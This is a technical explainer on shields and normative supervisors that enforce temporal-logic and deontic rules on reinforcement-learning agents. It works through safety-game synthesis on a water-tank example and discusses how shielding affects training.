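# Shields and normative supervisors for reinforcement-learning agents: enforcing temporal-logic and deontic specifications

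## What shields and normative supervisors are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Shields and normative supervisors are components that engineers add to an agent to make it follow explicit rules, whatever it has learned. A shield enforces a specification in temporal logic, the logic of what happens over time. A normative supervisor enforces a set of norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Both intervene in the agent's choice of action and leave the learning algorithm unchanged.

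*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone has to carry a package across a city without hitting a building. It moves over a grid one cell at a time, flying north, east, south or west. A southwest wind sometimes pushes it off course, so that an attempt to fly north ends in the cell to the northeast, and if a building stands there, the drone crashes. The agent starts training with no information about wind or buildings and learns what an action does by trying it, which is called exploration. Here a single unlucky trial can destroy a drone or injure someone.

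### Why a penalty is not enough

The standard model of this setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, including an initial state; a set of actions; a function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action; and a function that gives the reward for each step. For the drone, the states are the cells of the grid. Flying north from cell 4A leads to cell 4B with probability p and to cell 5B, where a building stands, with probability 1 − p. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight of later rewards. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return.

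A large negative reward for every crash does not guarantee that the drone will stay away from buildings. The agent receives the penalty only after it has crashed, so the penalty cannot prevent the first crashes of training. Later, the agent learns to maximise its average reward, which can favour frequent small gains over avoiding a rare disaster. For example, a short cut might earn 10 points more than the detour but end in a crash once in 1,000 flights. A penalty of 5,000 points lowers the short cut's average by only about 5 points per flight, so the short cut still scores higher. A bigger penalty would make the detour score higher, but someone must know the probabilities well enough to set it, and even then a learned policy only approximates the best one.

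*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a simulation in which an agent learned to drive a car around a block. Each crash into a wall brought a penalty and a restart. The agent's rewards rose over time, but it was still crashing when the simulation ended. The same kind of agent with a shield never crashed. Some of the unshielded agent's late crashes may have come from its randomised exploration rule rather than its learned behaviour, but they would do the same damage.

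The literature also contains limited discussion of how to select punishments and where to apply them, according to Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022). Rewarding obedience can fail too. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Emery Neufeld and Agata Ciabattoni of TU Wien describe scenarios in which the agent either ignores a norm or delays to collect the reward for keeping it, regardless of the reward's size.

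A shield enforces the rule separately from the reward. It sits between the policy and the environment and allows an action only if the agent can still satisfy the specification afterwards. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Neither depends on the policy's internals, so the same shield works for a half-trained neural network and a finished one, and it protects the environment both during and after training.

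Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to ensure that the specification holds at all times and to restrict the agent as little as possible. An agent that never attempts an unsafe action should behave as if the shield were absent. Könighofer and colleagues stress in their 2025 overview that the guarantee is relative to a model of the environment. If the model omits something that matters for safety, such as a crane that went up last week, the shield cannot keep the drone away from it.

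### Temporal logic and safety properties

A guarantee needs an exact statement of what it guarantees. Most work on shields uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, a sequence of steps at each of which certain basic statements hold. LTL adds temporal operators to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic:

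- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- G p ("always", from "globally"): p holds at every step from now on.
- F p ("eventually", from "finally"): p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the notation with a hot-water tank whose inflow valve a learning agent controls. One of their requirements is G(level > 0), in English: "At every step there is water in the tank." Another protects the valve from wear:

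G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

This formula means that at every step, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it is also closed at the two steps after that. With one-second steps, a valve that has just shut stays shut for at least three seconds.

Both formulas are safety properties, which means that every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can repair it. Once the tank has run dry, for example, the trace has permanently violated G(level > 0). A shield can enforce such a property because each violation occurs at a particular step, and the shield can act before it.

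"The drone eventually delivers the package", F delivered, is a different type of requirement, a liveness property. No finite stretch of flight violates it, because the drone may still deliver later, so there is no offending action to block. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shield synthesis* that a shield that interferes as little as possible would put off intervening for as long as it could, which for a liveness property means forever. Blocking every move that makes delivery impossible would not guarantee delivery either, since a drone that can always still deliver may never do so. They therefore aim only to ensure that the shield's corrections preserve a liveness property the system already satisfies.

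Adding a deadline makes "the drone reaches its target" a safety property. If the drone must arrive within 30 minutes, anyone can see after that time whether it has failed.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Rules for people usually describe what people ought to do rather than what never happens, and people sometimes break them. Deontic logic was made for such rules, and its basic notions can be illustrated with road traffic. An obligation is something an agent must do, such as stopping the car when pedestrians are at a crossing. A prohibition is something an agent must not do, such as driving faster than 50 km/h within the city limits. A permission is something an agent may do, such as exceeding that limit when driving an ambulance on an emergency call.

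These notions can be partly defined in terms of one another. Forbidding an action means obliging the agent not to do it, and an action is permitted in a weak sense if no rule forbids it. The ambulance is permitted in a stronger sense, because an explicit rule exempts it from a prohibition. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for learning agents, such a permission defeats a contrary obligation as soon as the known facts imply the permission's condition. Logicians write O, F and P for obligatory, forbidden and permitted in deontic formulas, but F means "eventually" in LTL formulas.

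Norms can also regulate what happens after a violation. AIhub's article gives two driving rules as an example. A driver must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force when another obligation has been violated. Such obligations matter because agents cannot always avoid violations. The car behind may come too close, for example, and the driver can still respond in better or worse ways.

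### Two lines of work

The idea of a shield comes from hardware verification. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues considered designs too complex for model checking, which automatically proves that a design meets its specification. Reactive synthesis generates a correct design directly from a specification, but the specification must be complete, and writing one can be as hard as building the design. They instead proposed attaching a small component, the shield, to the finished design. The shield monitors inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would violate one of a few critical properties. Because the shield is constructed from these properties without using the design's internals, it also suits third-party components whose source code is unavailable.

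One example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never be green at the same time, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red briefly before green switches from one road to the other. Earlier methods of runtime enforcement, which corrects a system while it runs, could halt a program when it violated a rule or delay its actions until they were shown to be safe. But a traffic light must show a signal at every step, so corrections must happen immediately, without knowledge of what the controller will do next.

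The choice of correction affects how long the shield must override the controller, as Könighofer and colleagues (2017) show in a later version of the example. The controller wrongly turns both lights green and at the next step outputs green for the first road only. If the shield corrected the error by giving the second road green, it must now insert a red phase, overriding the controller a second time. If it gave both roads red, it can hand back control immediately. Bloem and colleagues' construction limits the shield to at most k consecutive steps of deviation from the controller's output after a violation. If a second violation occurs during that recovery period, the shield continues to enforce the properties but no longer keeps its deviations small.

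Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. The hardware shield needed only the properties, but theirs also needs a description of how the agent's environment responds to its actions, because a tank or a car has its own dynamics. This description is an abstraction, a finite, simplified model that must include every behaviour possible in the real environment. It can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination.

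The normative supervisor draws on two other fields. Researchers in normative multi-agent systems study how norms can regulate the behaviour of software agents and how to tell whether an agent complies. Those in machine ethics study how to make autonomous systems act as a moral agent would. Both fields had produced formal accounts of norms but had rarely connected them to agents that learn. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) put a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules, into the control loop of an already trained agent. The agent played a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts earns points but a norm forbids it. Part of the motive was to make norms easier to change. When ethical requirements are built into the reward, even a small change to them means retraining the policy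 from scratch. The supervisor instead reads its norms from a separate norm base that anyone in charge can edit.

### Computed in advance or derived at every step

Engineers compute a shield before the agent starts, taking into account what could happen after each action. In the water tank example, the tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and an opened valve must stay open for three seconds. If no water flows out in that time, the level can rise by 6 litres. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 would break no rule at that moment, but the level could reach the limit before the agent was allowed to close the valve.

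At every step while the agent runs, the supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues receives the current state and the possible actions, derives from the norm base which actions comply, and passes only those to the policy, which picks the one it rates highest. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) present this runtime filtering as the main difference from shielding, since the norms can change during operation and the new norms apply from the next decision. A shield is computed for one specification and has to be recomputed for a new one. To allow such changes, the supervisor must call the theorem prover before every action, an overhead that its designers describe as substantial though not prohibitive in their game.

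Neufeld and colleagues also acknowledge in the 2022 article that their supervisor cannot plan. It judges only the next move, so Pac-Man can take a series of permitted steps into a corridor between two edible ghosts, where every remaining move may violate the norm. A shield would have to rule out the corridor beforehand, provided the model of the game allowed some safe way to play. If no safe way exists, no shield can be computed, and Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirement where possible. The supervisor can still act when every move is forbidden, because it ranks the moves and offers the policy the least bad one.

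## Building a shield from a temporal-logic specification

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game. They translate the formula into a finite automaton, describe the environment with a second automaton, and combine the two into a game between the agent and its environment. Treating the environment as a player means planning for the worst case in everything the agent does not control, such as how much water people draw from a tank.

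### From the formula to a safety automaton

A safety automaton has a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a set Q⁺ of safe states and a transition function δ. At each step it reads a label l, which records an observation of the environment, and the agent's action a, then moves from its current state q to δ(q, l, a). A run satisfies the specification if the automaton never leaves Q⁺. For LTL formulas, Alshiekh and colleagues use Kupferman and Vardi's 2001 method, which checks whether a formula is a safety property and computes its automaton.

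In the hot-water tank, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second and a closed one nothing. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second, depending on demand. The complete formula limits the level from below and above and makes each valve setting, open or closed, last at least three seconds:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

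The automaton for this formula has six safe states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two seconds, or three or more. The valve may change only after three seconds. The automaton moves to an additional error state if the valve changes too early or if the level, in whole litres, leaves the range from 1 to 99 (above 0 and below 100). The safe states don't need to record the level, because the two level rules apply to each step separately.

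### The abstraction as a second automaton

The safety automaton can detect an overflow but cannot predict one, because it contains no information about how fast the tank fills. The abstraction provides that information. Alshiekh and colleagues also write it as an automaton that reads labels and actions, and an observer function f assigns a label to every state of the real environment. The automaton qualifies as an abstraction if it stays in its safe states on every run that the real environment can produce. It therefore reaches its error state only on runs that the engineers ruled out as impossible.

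The tank's abstraction has 100 ordinary states, one for each one-litre band from 0–1 to 99–100. With the valve open, the level rises by between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2 litres per second. With the valve closed, it falls by between 0 and 1 litre per second. The abstraction omits the probability of each change. It also omits the heater, whose energy use depends on the water level in an unspecified way. The agent has to learn that relationship, but the shield does not need it.

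### The safety game

The game runs both automata side by side. If M is the set of states of the abstraction, M⁺ its safe states and δₘ its transition function, the game has these components:

- Its states are the pairs (q, m), with q from Q and m from M.
- It starts in (q₀, m₀), the pair of initial states.
- The environment's moves are the labels in a set L, and the agent's moves are the actions in a set A.
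- After label l and action a, the game moves from (q, m) to (δ(q, l, a), δₘ(m, l, a)).
- The safe states are (Q⁺ × M) ∪ (Q × (M ∖ M⁺)).

The last line means that a game state is safe if the specification still holds or if the abstraction has reached its error state. The error state counts as safe because it is reached only when the environment has done something the abstraction rules out, and the agent has to win only against environments that fit the abstraction. Otherwise, the environment could win with impossible moves, such as adding 50 litres in a second.

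The game for the tank has 602 states. Pairing the six automaton states with the 100 levels gives 600 of them. Alshiekh and colleagues get the other two by merging all violations of the specification into one error state and all departures from the abstraction into one "paradise" state, from which the agent always wins.

In this definition, each round begins with an observation, and the agent responds with an action. In the drone game of Könighofer and colleagues, the agent moves first and the wind then determines where the drone ends up. Actions and observations alternate in both versions, and only the start of the round differs. The tank example is easier to follow in the second order, where the agent sets the valve and then the level changes.

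### Computing the winning region

Some safe states are already lost. A car driving towards a cliff at full speed has not yet fallen, but beyond some point no amount of braking will stop it in time. The winning region W leaves out such states and keeps only those from which the agent can stay safe for ever. A simple procedure finds it by elimination:

1. Start with W₀, the set of all safe game states.
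2. Remove each state in which some observation leaves the agent with no action that leads to a state still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

In symbols, with g standing for a game state, each pass computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : for every l ∈ L there is an a ∈ A with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ}.

The pass must be repeated because removing one state can require removing its neighbours. The procedure must end, since the game has finitely many states and each pass except the last removes at least one. The result is a fixed point, a set that another pass would leave unchanged.

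Könighofer and colleagues describe the same computation as growing a set of dangerous states backwards from the unsafe ones. In their drone example, cell 4A is dangerous because whether the drone flies north or east, the wind may carry it into the building at 5B. The next passes add the cells from which the wind can force a crash within two steps, and then within three.

### The tank in numbers

For the tank, the elimination can be done by hand in whole litres. The first pass removes six states in which the agent cannot change the valve setting and a violation may occur in the next second. If the valve has been open for only one or two seconds, it must stay open, and at level 98 or 99 the tank may gain 2 litres and exceed 99. If the valve has been closed for only one or two seconds, it must stay closed, and at level 1 the tank may run dry. The second pass removes three more states, from which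 the environment can force one of those six: levels 96 and 97 with the valve open for one second, and level 2 with the valve closed for one second. The third pass removes nothing.

| How long the valve has kept its setting | Settings the wear rule allows next | Levels in the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | Open | 1–95 |
| Open for 2 seconds | Open | 1–97 |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | Open or closed | 1–99 |
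| Closed for 1 second | Closed | 3–99 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | Closed | 2–99 |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | Open or closed | 1–99 |

Only nine of the 594 combinations of valve history and level from 1 to 99 are losing. This is consistent with Alshiekh and colleagues, who state that all but a few states of the game are winning.

The limit of 93 litres for opening the valve follows from the first row of the table. In the worst case, the level rises by 2 litres in each of the three compulsory seconds, so it would reach 99 litres from 93, but 100 from 94.

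The same reasoning applies to closing the valve, after which the tank loses at most 1 litre per second. If the agent closes the valve at level 4, the level can fall to 3, 2 and then 1 before the agent may open it again. If the agent closes it at level 3, the level can fall to 0. The shield therefore keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4, the other limit that Alshiekh and colleagues report. The tank might not run empty from level 3 if demand is low, but the agent cannot count on that.

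Two further restrictions follow from the table. The agent must close an open valve at level 98 or 99 as soon as the wear rule permits, and must open a closed valve at level 1. Neither action leads to another emergency, because closing at 99 leaves plenty of water for three seconds, and after opening at 1 the inflow of at least 1 litre per second covers the largest possible outflow.

### From the winning region to a shield

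The finished shield is a finite-state machine whose states are the states of the game. It keeps track of the current game state g and, when it receives label l, computes the set

{a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

A preemptive shield passes this set to the agent, and a post-posed shield replaces any action outside the set with a fixed member of it. The shield then updates g with the label and the action the agent actually took. W already contains all the planning, so at run time the shield only looks up where each action leads. Engineers can delete states that a shielded agent can never reach.

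### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield keeps the specification, that it always leaves the agent an action, and that it blocks nothing unnecessarily.

The first proof follows the run step by step. The game starts in W, and every allowed action leads to another state in W, so the run never leaves W. All states in W are safe, so by the definition of safe game states, the specification can fail only after the abstraction has reached its error state. If the abstraction is right, it never reaches that state. The proof holds however the agent picks among the allowed actions.

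The elimination rule prevents deadlock. A state remains in W only if, for every possible observation, at least one action leads back into W, so the set of allowed actions is never empty.

Permissiveness is harder to prove. The shield blocks an action only when the environment could then force a violation using steps that the abstraction permits. Because the specification is a safety property, that violation would occur after finitely many steps. The proof constructs an alternative environment that is consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, but in which all permitted next steps are equally likely. Every finite sequence of permitted steps then has a probability above zero, so if the agent took a blocked action, no later behaviour could reduce the risk of a violation to zero. Any shield that guarantees safety in every environment matching the abstraction must therefore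 block the action too.

This makes the shield maximally permissive relative to the abstraction, but it may be stricter than the real tank requires. For example, if people always drew at least half a litre per second, the level could rise by at most 1.5 litres per second, so opening the valve at 94 would bring it to 98.5 at most. The shield would still block this action because the abstraction allows an outflow of zero, though a tighter abstraction would remove the restriction.

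Researchers call such a shield "correct by construction" because the method of building it guarantees the property, so nobody has to verify the result separately. The guarantee covers only the step from the two automata to the shield. It does not ensure that the formula includes every important requirement. For example, the tank's formula does not constrain temperature, so the shield would let the water go cold. The guarantee also does not ensure that the abstraction or the labels are accurate. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Finally, the proof concerns the algorithm, so a programming error in the software that runs it could still produce a faulty shield.

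### When no winning strategy exists

If the initial state of the game lies outside W, the environment can force a violation from the start, and the specification is unrealisable.

This happens, for example, if the tank's limit is 7 litres instead of 100 and everything else stays the same. Opening the valve at level 1 can raise the level to 1 + 6 = 7, which is already the limit, and opening it at a higher level is worse. So the agent can never safely open the valve, but if it leaves the valve closed, the tank eventually runs dry. If the valve is open at the start, the agent must close it before the tank fills, and then it faces the same problem. The elimination procedure therefore removes every state. With a limit of 8 litres, the agent has a winning strategy, which is to open the valve at level 1, wait three seconds, and close it once the level is at least 4.

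Whether a shield can enforce a specification also depends on the starting state. In the 100-litre tank, the table allows a level of at most 95 when the valve has been open for one second, so switching on the shield at level 97 is too late.

An empty winning region does not tell an engineer which requirements clash. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for a short sequence of environment moves that exposes the conflict. In one of their examples, the environment sets a whole number x and the system sets a whole number y at each step, under the specification

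G((x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x)).

The environment wins by playing x = 1 and then x = 2. The first move requires y to be above 1 at the second step, and the second move requires y to be below 2 at that step, but no whole number lies between 1 and 2. To find such sequences, the method writes out the formula for k steps and uses a solver to check whether some choice of x values violates it for every choice of y values. No such choice exists for k = 1, and for k = 2 the solver returns x = 1, 2.

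Some conflicts arise only when the environment reacts to the system. In the 7-litre tank, the explanation would be "draw water while the valve is closed, and fill at full speed while it is open". The method of Rodríguez and colleagues can also search for these conditional explanations, and it finds one whenever the environment can force a violation within k steps. Fixed sequences are easier to read, but searching only for them can miss conflicts.

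Once the engineers understand the conflict, they can relax a requirement. For example, reducing the compulsory time from three seconds to two would resolve the conflict for the 7-litre tank, because opening at level 1 could then raise the level to at most 5.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of repair. Its example is a mine pump that must run after high water and stay off after methane, because pumping could ignite the gas. The specification is realisable only on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, since the pump would then have to be both on and off at the next step. If they do occur together, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If this makes the specification unrealisable, a program that learns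 logical rules from examples weakens the guarantees as well, and a synthesis tool builds a new shield.

The new shield guarantees only the weakened rules. When the mine faces flooding and explosion at the same time, protection against one of them has to be weakened, and the program determines how without anyone rewriting the specification by hand. People can read the repaired rules to check this choice, but given the consequences, they would presumably want to do so before the pump restarts.

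### How the cost grows

Könighofer and colleagues state that the backward computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph. Achieving this requires following the transitions back from the unsafe states instead of rechecking every state in each pass. The main problem is the size of the graph, which has up to |Q| × |M| states, each with up to |L| × |A| outgoing transitions.

Both factors can grow quickly. The tank's automaton needs two states for every second of compulsory valve time, so a minimum of 60 seconds would require 120 states and a game of about 12,000. Adding components to the environment enlarges the game faster, because their states multiply. If a rule linked two of the original tanks, for example by forbidding both valves to be open together, the game would have about 600 × 600 = 360,000 states. A third tank would bring it to 216 million.

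The computation needed to build a shield does not depend on details that the abstraction leaves out or on the size of the agent's neural network, so shields are feasible in environments where computing the best policy by the same methods would not be. In the published version of their study, Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields on a desktop computer in less than a second for the tank, under 2 seconds for grid worlds of up to 15 by 9 cells, 2 seconds for the simulated car and under 7 seconds for a small Pac-Man maze. These problems are small, and Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may require far more.

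The human effort of building a shield is harder to measure. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement-learning research because it takes expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. Their Python library, Tempestpy, computes a shield once before training and connects it to standard learning software. The user supplies a model and a safety property, and can replace the model's probabilities with an adversary's choices to get worst-case guarantees like those of the safety game. In states where no action meets the safety requirement, a preemptive shield allows the least risky actions so that the agent can keep running. The library's companion collection of grid worlds comes with automatically generated models, but someone still has to write the model for other environments.

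### Formulas about numbers

In ordinary LTL the basic statements are simply true or false. The tank's formula contains "level < 100", but to the translation this is one indivisible statement, and someone has to divide the range of levels into labels by hand. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, extend shields to formulas whose basic statements compare numbers. A "theory" here is a set of rules for some kind of data, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers. In their running example, the environment again sets x and the system sets y:

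G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x)).

Both variables can take infinitely many values, so the elimination procedure cannot list every case. Instead, it groups the values of x by the options they leave the system. Only the statements x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x matter. If x is 9, the system can choose which of y > 9 and y ≤ x is true, but exactly one of them must be. If x is below 9, it can also make both false, for example by choosing y = 2 when x = 0. If x is 10 or more, it can make either or both true but cannot make both false. The infinitely many inputs therefore reduce to three cases, and the procedure produces an ordinary LTL formula about those cases that is realisable if and only if the original is. Standard tools can then compute its winning region.

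At run time, the shield determines which case applies to the current x and checks whether the proposed y keeps the game in the winning region. If the proposed y does not, a solver finds a number that does. Suppose x takes the values 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, while the agent proposes 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11 for y. The shield accepts the first four proposals. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because x was 5 at the previous step, and at most 10 because x is now 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only number that satisfies both conditions. When several numbers would work, the shield can return the one closest to the agent's proposal.

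The most permissive shield now takes extra computation. To decide whether a specification is realisable, a tool can ignore inputs that leave the system more options than some other input, since a hostile environment would never choose them. Dropping the case "x below 9" in the example speeds up the computation and keeps the shield correct. But the shield then treats x = 0 like x = 9 and overrides y = 2, even though y = 2 is safe when x = 0. Rodríguez and colleagues note that engineers usually forgo the most permissive shield for efficiency. A shield that follows a single precomputed strategy instead of the whole winning region needs even less computation but interferes more.

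On 13 specifications from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, the newer shields took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce a final output, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the earlier method. That is fast enough for most control loops. The newer method applies to any theory in which a program can always decide whether statements of the form "there are values such that for all other values …" are true, which includes linear arithmetic. In its logic, however, each comparison uses values from a single step. A formula can require y to be above 9 at the next step, but it cannot directly express that the next water level equals the current level plus the inflow, so modeling how the tank fills would still need an abstraction.

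### Goals the agent must keep within reach

Georgescu and colleagues also extend the specification language, to include goals that the agent should achieve repeatedly. They use a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment satisfies the assumptions, the system satisfies the guarantees". Each side can contain conditions on the initial state, rules for every step, and recurring goals of the form GF p, meaning that p holds infinitely often. Restricting specifications to this form reduces synthesis time from doubly exponential, for full LTL, to polynomial.

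The winning region of a GR(1) game contains the states from which the system can follow its step rules and still achieve its recurring goals. A shield built from this region blocks actions that would let the environment trap the agent in a loop that never reaches one of the goals. The shield keeps the goals achievable but, as Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge, does not force the agent to achieve them.

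Könighofer and colleagues mention one way to close this gap. If the shield never lets the goal become impossible, and the agent keeps choosing random actions from time to time, as many learning algorithms do during exploration, then under suitable conditions the agent will eventually reach the goal. This guarantee depends on how the agent chooses its actions, whereas the guarantee for safety properties holds for any policy.

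## How a shield changes training and task performance

The safety guarantee holds for any policy, but a shield affects which policy the agent learns. It limits what the agent can try and, in some designs, changes the rewards the agent learns from. A shielded agent can therefore learn faster or slower than an unshielded one, and its final policy can earn more or less reward.

### Placing the shield before or after the choice

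With a preemptive shield, each step of training has four parts:

1. The shield reads the label of the current state and combines it with its own state to work out which actions are safe.
2. The agent receives the list of safe actions and picks one.
3. The environment carries out the action and returns a new state and a reward.
4. The agent updates its policy, and the shield updates its own state.

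A neural-network policy often outputs a probability for each action. Action masking applies the shield by setting the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scaling up the others so that they add up to 1. If the drone's network gives north a probability of 0.5, east 0.3 and west 0.2, and the shield forbids north, the drone flies east with probability 0.6 and west with probability 0.4.

Algorithms that learn the values of actions need a further adjustment. Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this type, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

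r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ in that state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark, restrict the maximum to allowed actions. The agent never tries a forbidden action, so its estimate for that action stays at an arbitrary starting value. If that value were high, states in which the action is forbidden would look better than they are.

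With a post-posed shield, the agent picks from all the actions. The shield then either passes that action to the environment or substitutes a safe one, and the agent learns from the result. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to know it has a shield.

Könighofer and colleagues compare the use of preemptive and post-posed shields in practice. A preemptive shield is easy to add if the learning algorithm accepts a mask, but can be difficult to add otherwise. Deep Q-learning, which estimates Q with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly, both have masked versions. A post-posed shield only has to overwrite the agent's output, but doing so can slow exploration and obscure which action earned which reward.

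The substitute action also affects what the agent explores. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish replacement, which uses a random safe action or a fixed failsafe action such as braking, from projection, which uses the safe action closest to the agent's choice. Projection suits continuous actions, such as motor thrust, because they have a natural measure of distance. However, it moves every unsafe choice to the boundary of the safe set, so the agent tries boundary actions unusually often. Similarly, replacement with a fixed failsafe action makes the agent try that action unusually often, while random replacement spreads the extra trials evenly over the safe actions.

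### Which action gets the reward

Suppose the agent chooses north, towards a building, and a post-posed shield sends the drone west instead. The agent can credit west with the reward that follows, but it also needs a reward to record for north. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalising north or giving it the same reward as west.

If flying west leads to an expected return of 8, sharing the reward moves the agent's estimate for north towards 8 as well. The agent then has no reason to prefer west, and its final policy may choose north. This is harmless while the shield is on, because the shield always replaces north with west, but the drone could crash if someone removes the shield.

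Subtracting a penalty of 2 whenever the shield intervenes would move the estimate for north towards 6 instead. An agent with perfect estimates would then choose west. But training produces only approximate estimates, and the agent may have visited some states too rarely to learn about them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the shield to stay on after training under both options.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single choice. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list, and picks a safe action from outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe. This keeps the outcome closer to the agent's preferences. It also lets the agent make several updates from one step. If all three actions on a list are unsafe, the agent can update its estimates for those three and for the substitute.

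*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, recommends that the critic, the part of an agent that estimates values, learn from the executed action and not only from the rejected one. Könighofer and colleagues similarly advise tying the reward to the action the shield chose.

The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues shows that this advice does not suit every algorithm. They trained agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that moved in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They used five algorithm variants, including deep Q-learning and two versions of PPO, with ten random seeds each. On the quadrotor task, they compared four ways of recording an intervention:

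| Record | Action updated | Reward used | Result on the quadrotor task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | Reward received | Much worse with projection than with replacement |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed | Reward received minus a penalty | Highest reward with both methods |
| Safe action | Executed | Reward received | Helped projection but hurt replacement |
| Both | Proposed and executed | Penalised for the proposed action, unchanged for the executed one | Helped projection but hurt replacement |

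Learning from the executed action harmed PPO most visibly. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, but a substituted action comes from the shield. Replacement also tends to change the action more than projection does, so the current policy would have been less likely to produce the substitute. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can also learn from actions its current policy didn't choose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using a penalty where possible and recording the safe action only for off-policy algorithms. They used a simple constant penalty and warn that on other tasks it may need careful tuning or may not work at all.

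### Why learning can still converge

Proofs that a learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy usually assume that the agent acts in an MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues preserve this assumption by treating the shield as part of the environment. They combine the two into a product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and a shield state q.

A preemptive shield removes the forbidden actions from each pair. A post-posed shield keeps all the actions but gives each unsafe one the consequences of its substitute. If the shield replaces action a with action b with probability ρ(b | s, q, a), the probability of reaching environment state s′ after proposing a is

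P′(s′ | s, q, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s, q, a) P(s′ | s, b).

The sum runs over all safe actions b, and P contains the transition probabilities of the original environment. The result is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on all such MDPs also converges with the shield. The argument adds no guarantee for algorithms that lack one without the shield, including many that use neural networks.

The convergence proof requires the agent to observe the shield's state. In the water tank, for example, the shield lets the agent close a valve that has been open for three seconds, but not one that has been open for one second. An agent that sees only the water level and the valve setting cannot distinguish these situations. When it chooses to close the valve, the valve sometimes closes and sometimes stays open, and how often it closes depends on the agent's earlier behaviour. No fixed MDP over the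 agent's observations describes this, so the proof no longer applies, although the shield still keeps the tank safe.

For simpler specifications, the shield may need no memory of its own, so the agent needs only the environment's state. This holds when the rule restricts each step separately, as in "never enter a cell with a building", and the current label determines the state of the abstraction.

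The replacement probabilities must also stay constant over time. They can depend on the environment, the shield and the agent's ranking, but if they change during training, the consequences of an unsafe choice also change, and estimates from earlier steps become outdated. Könighofer and colleagues state the same condition for a preemptive shield's restrictions. They also describe shields that tighten or relax their risk limits as the agent learns. The proof does not apply to these shields while the limits are changing.

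*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that continually adapts to data the agent gathers. This setting is particularly challenging, according to the paper, because the agent may need to explore beyond the currently allowed actions to improve the shield. This additional exploration can reduce safety.

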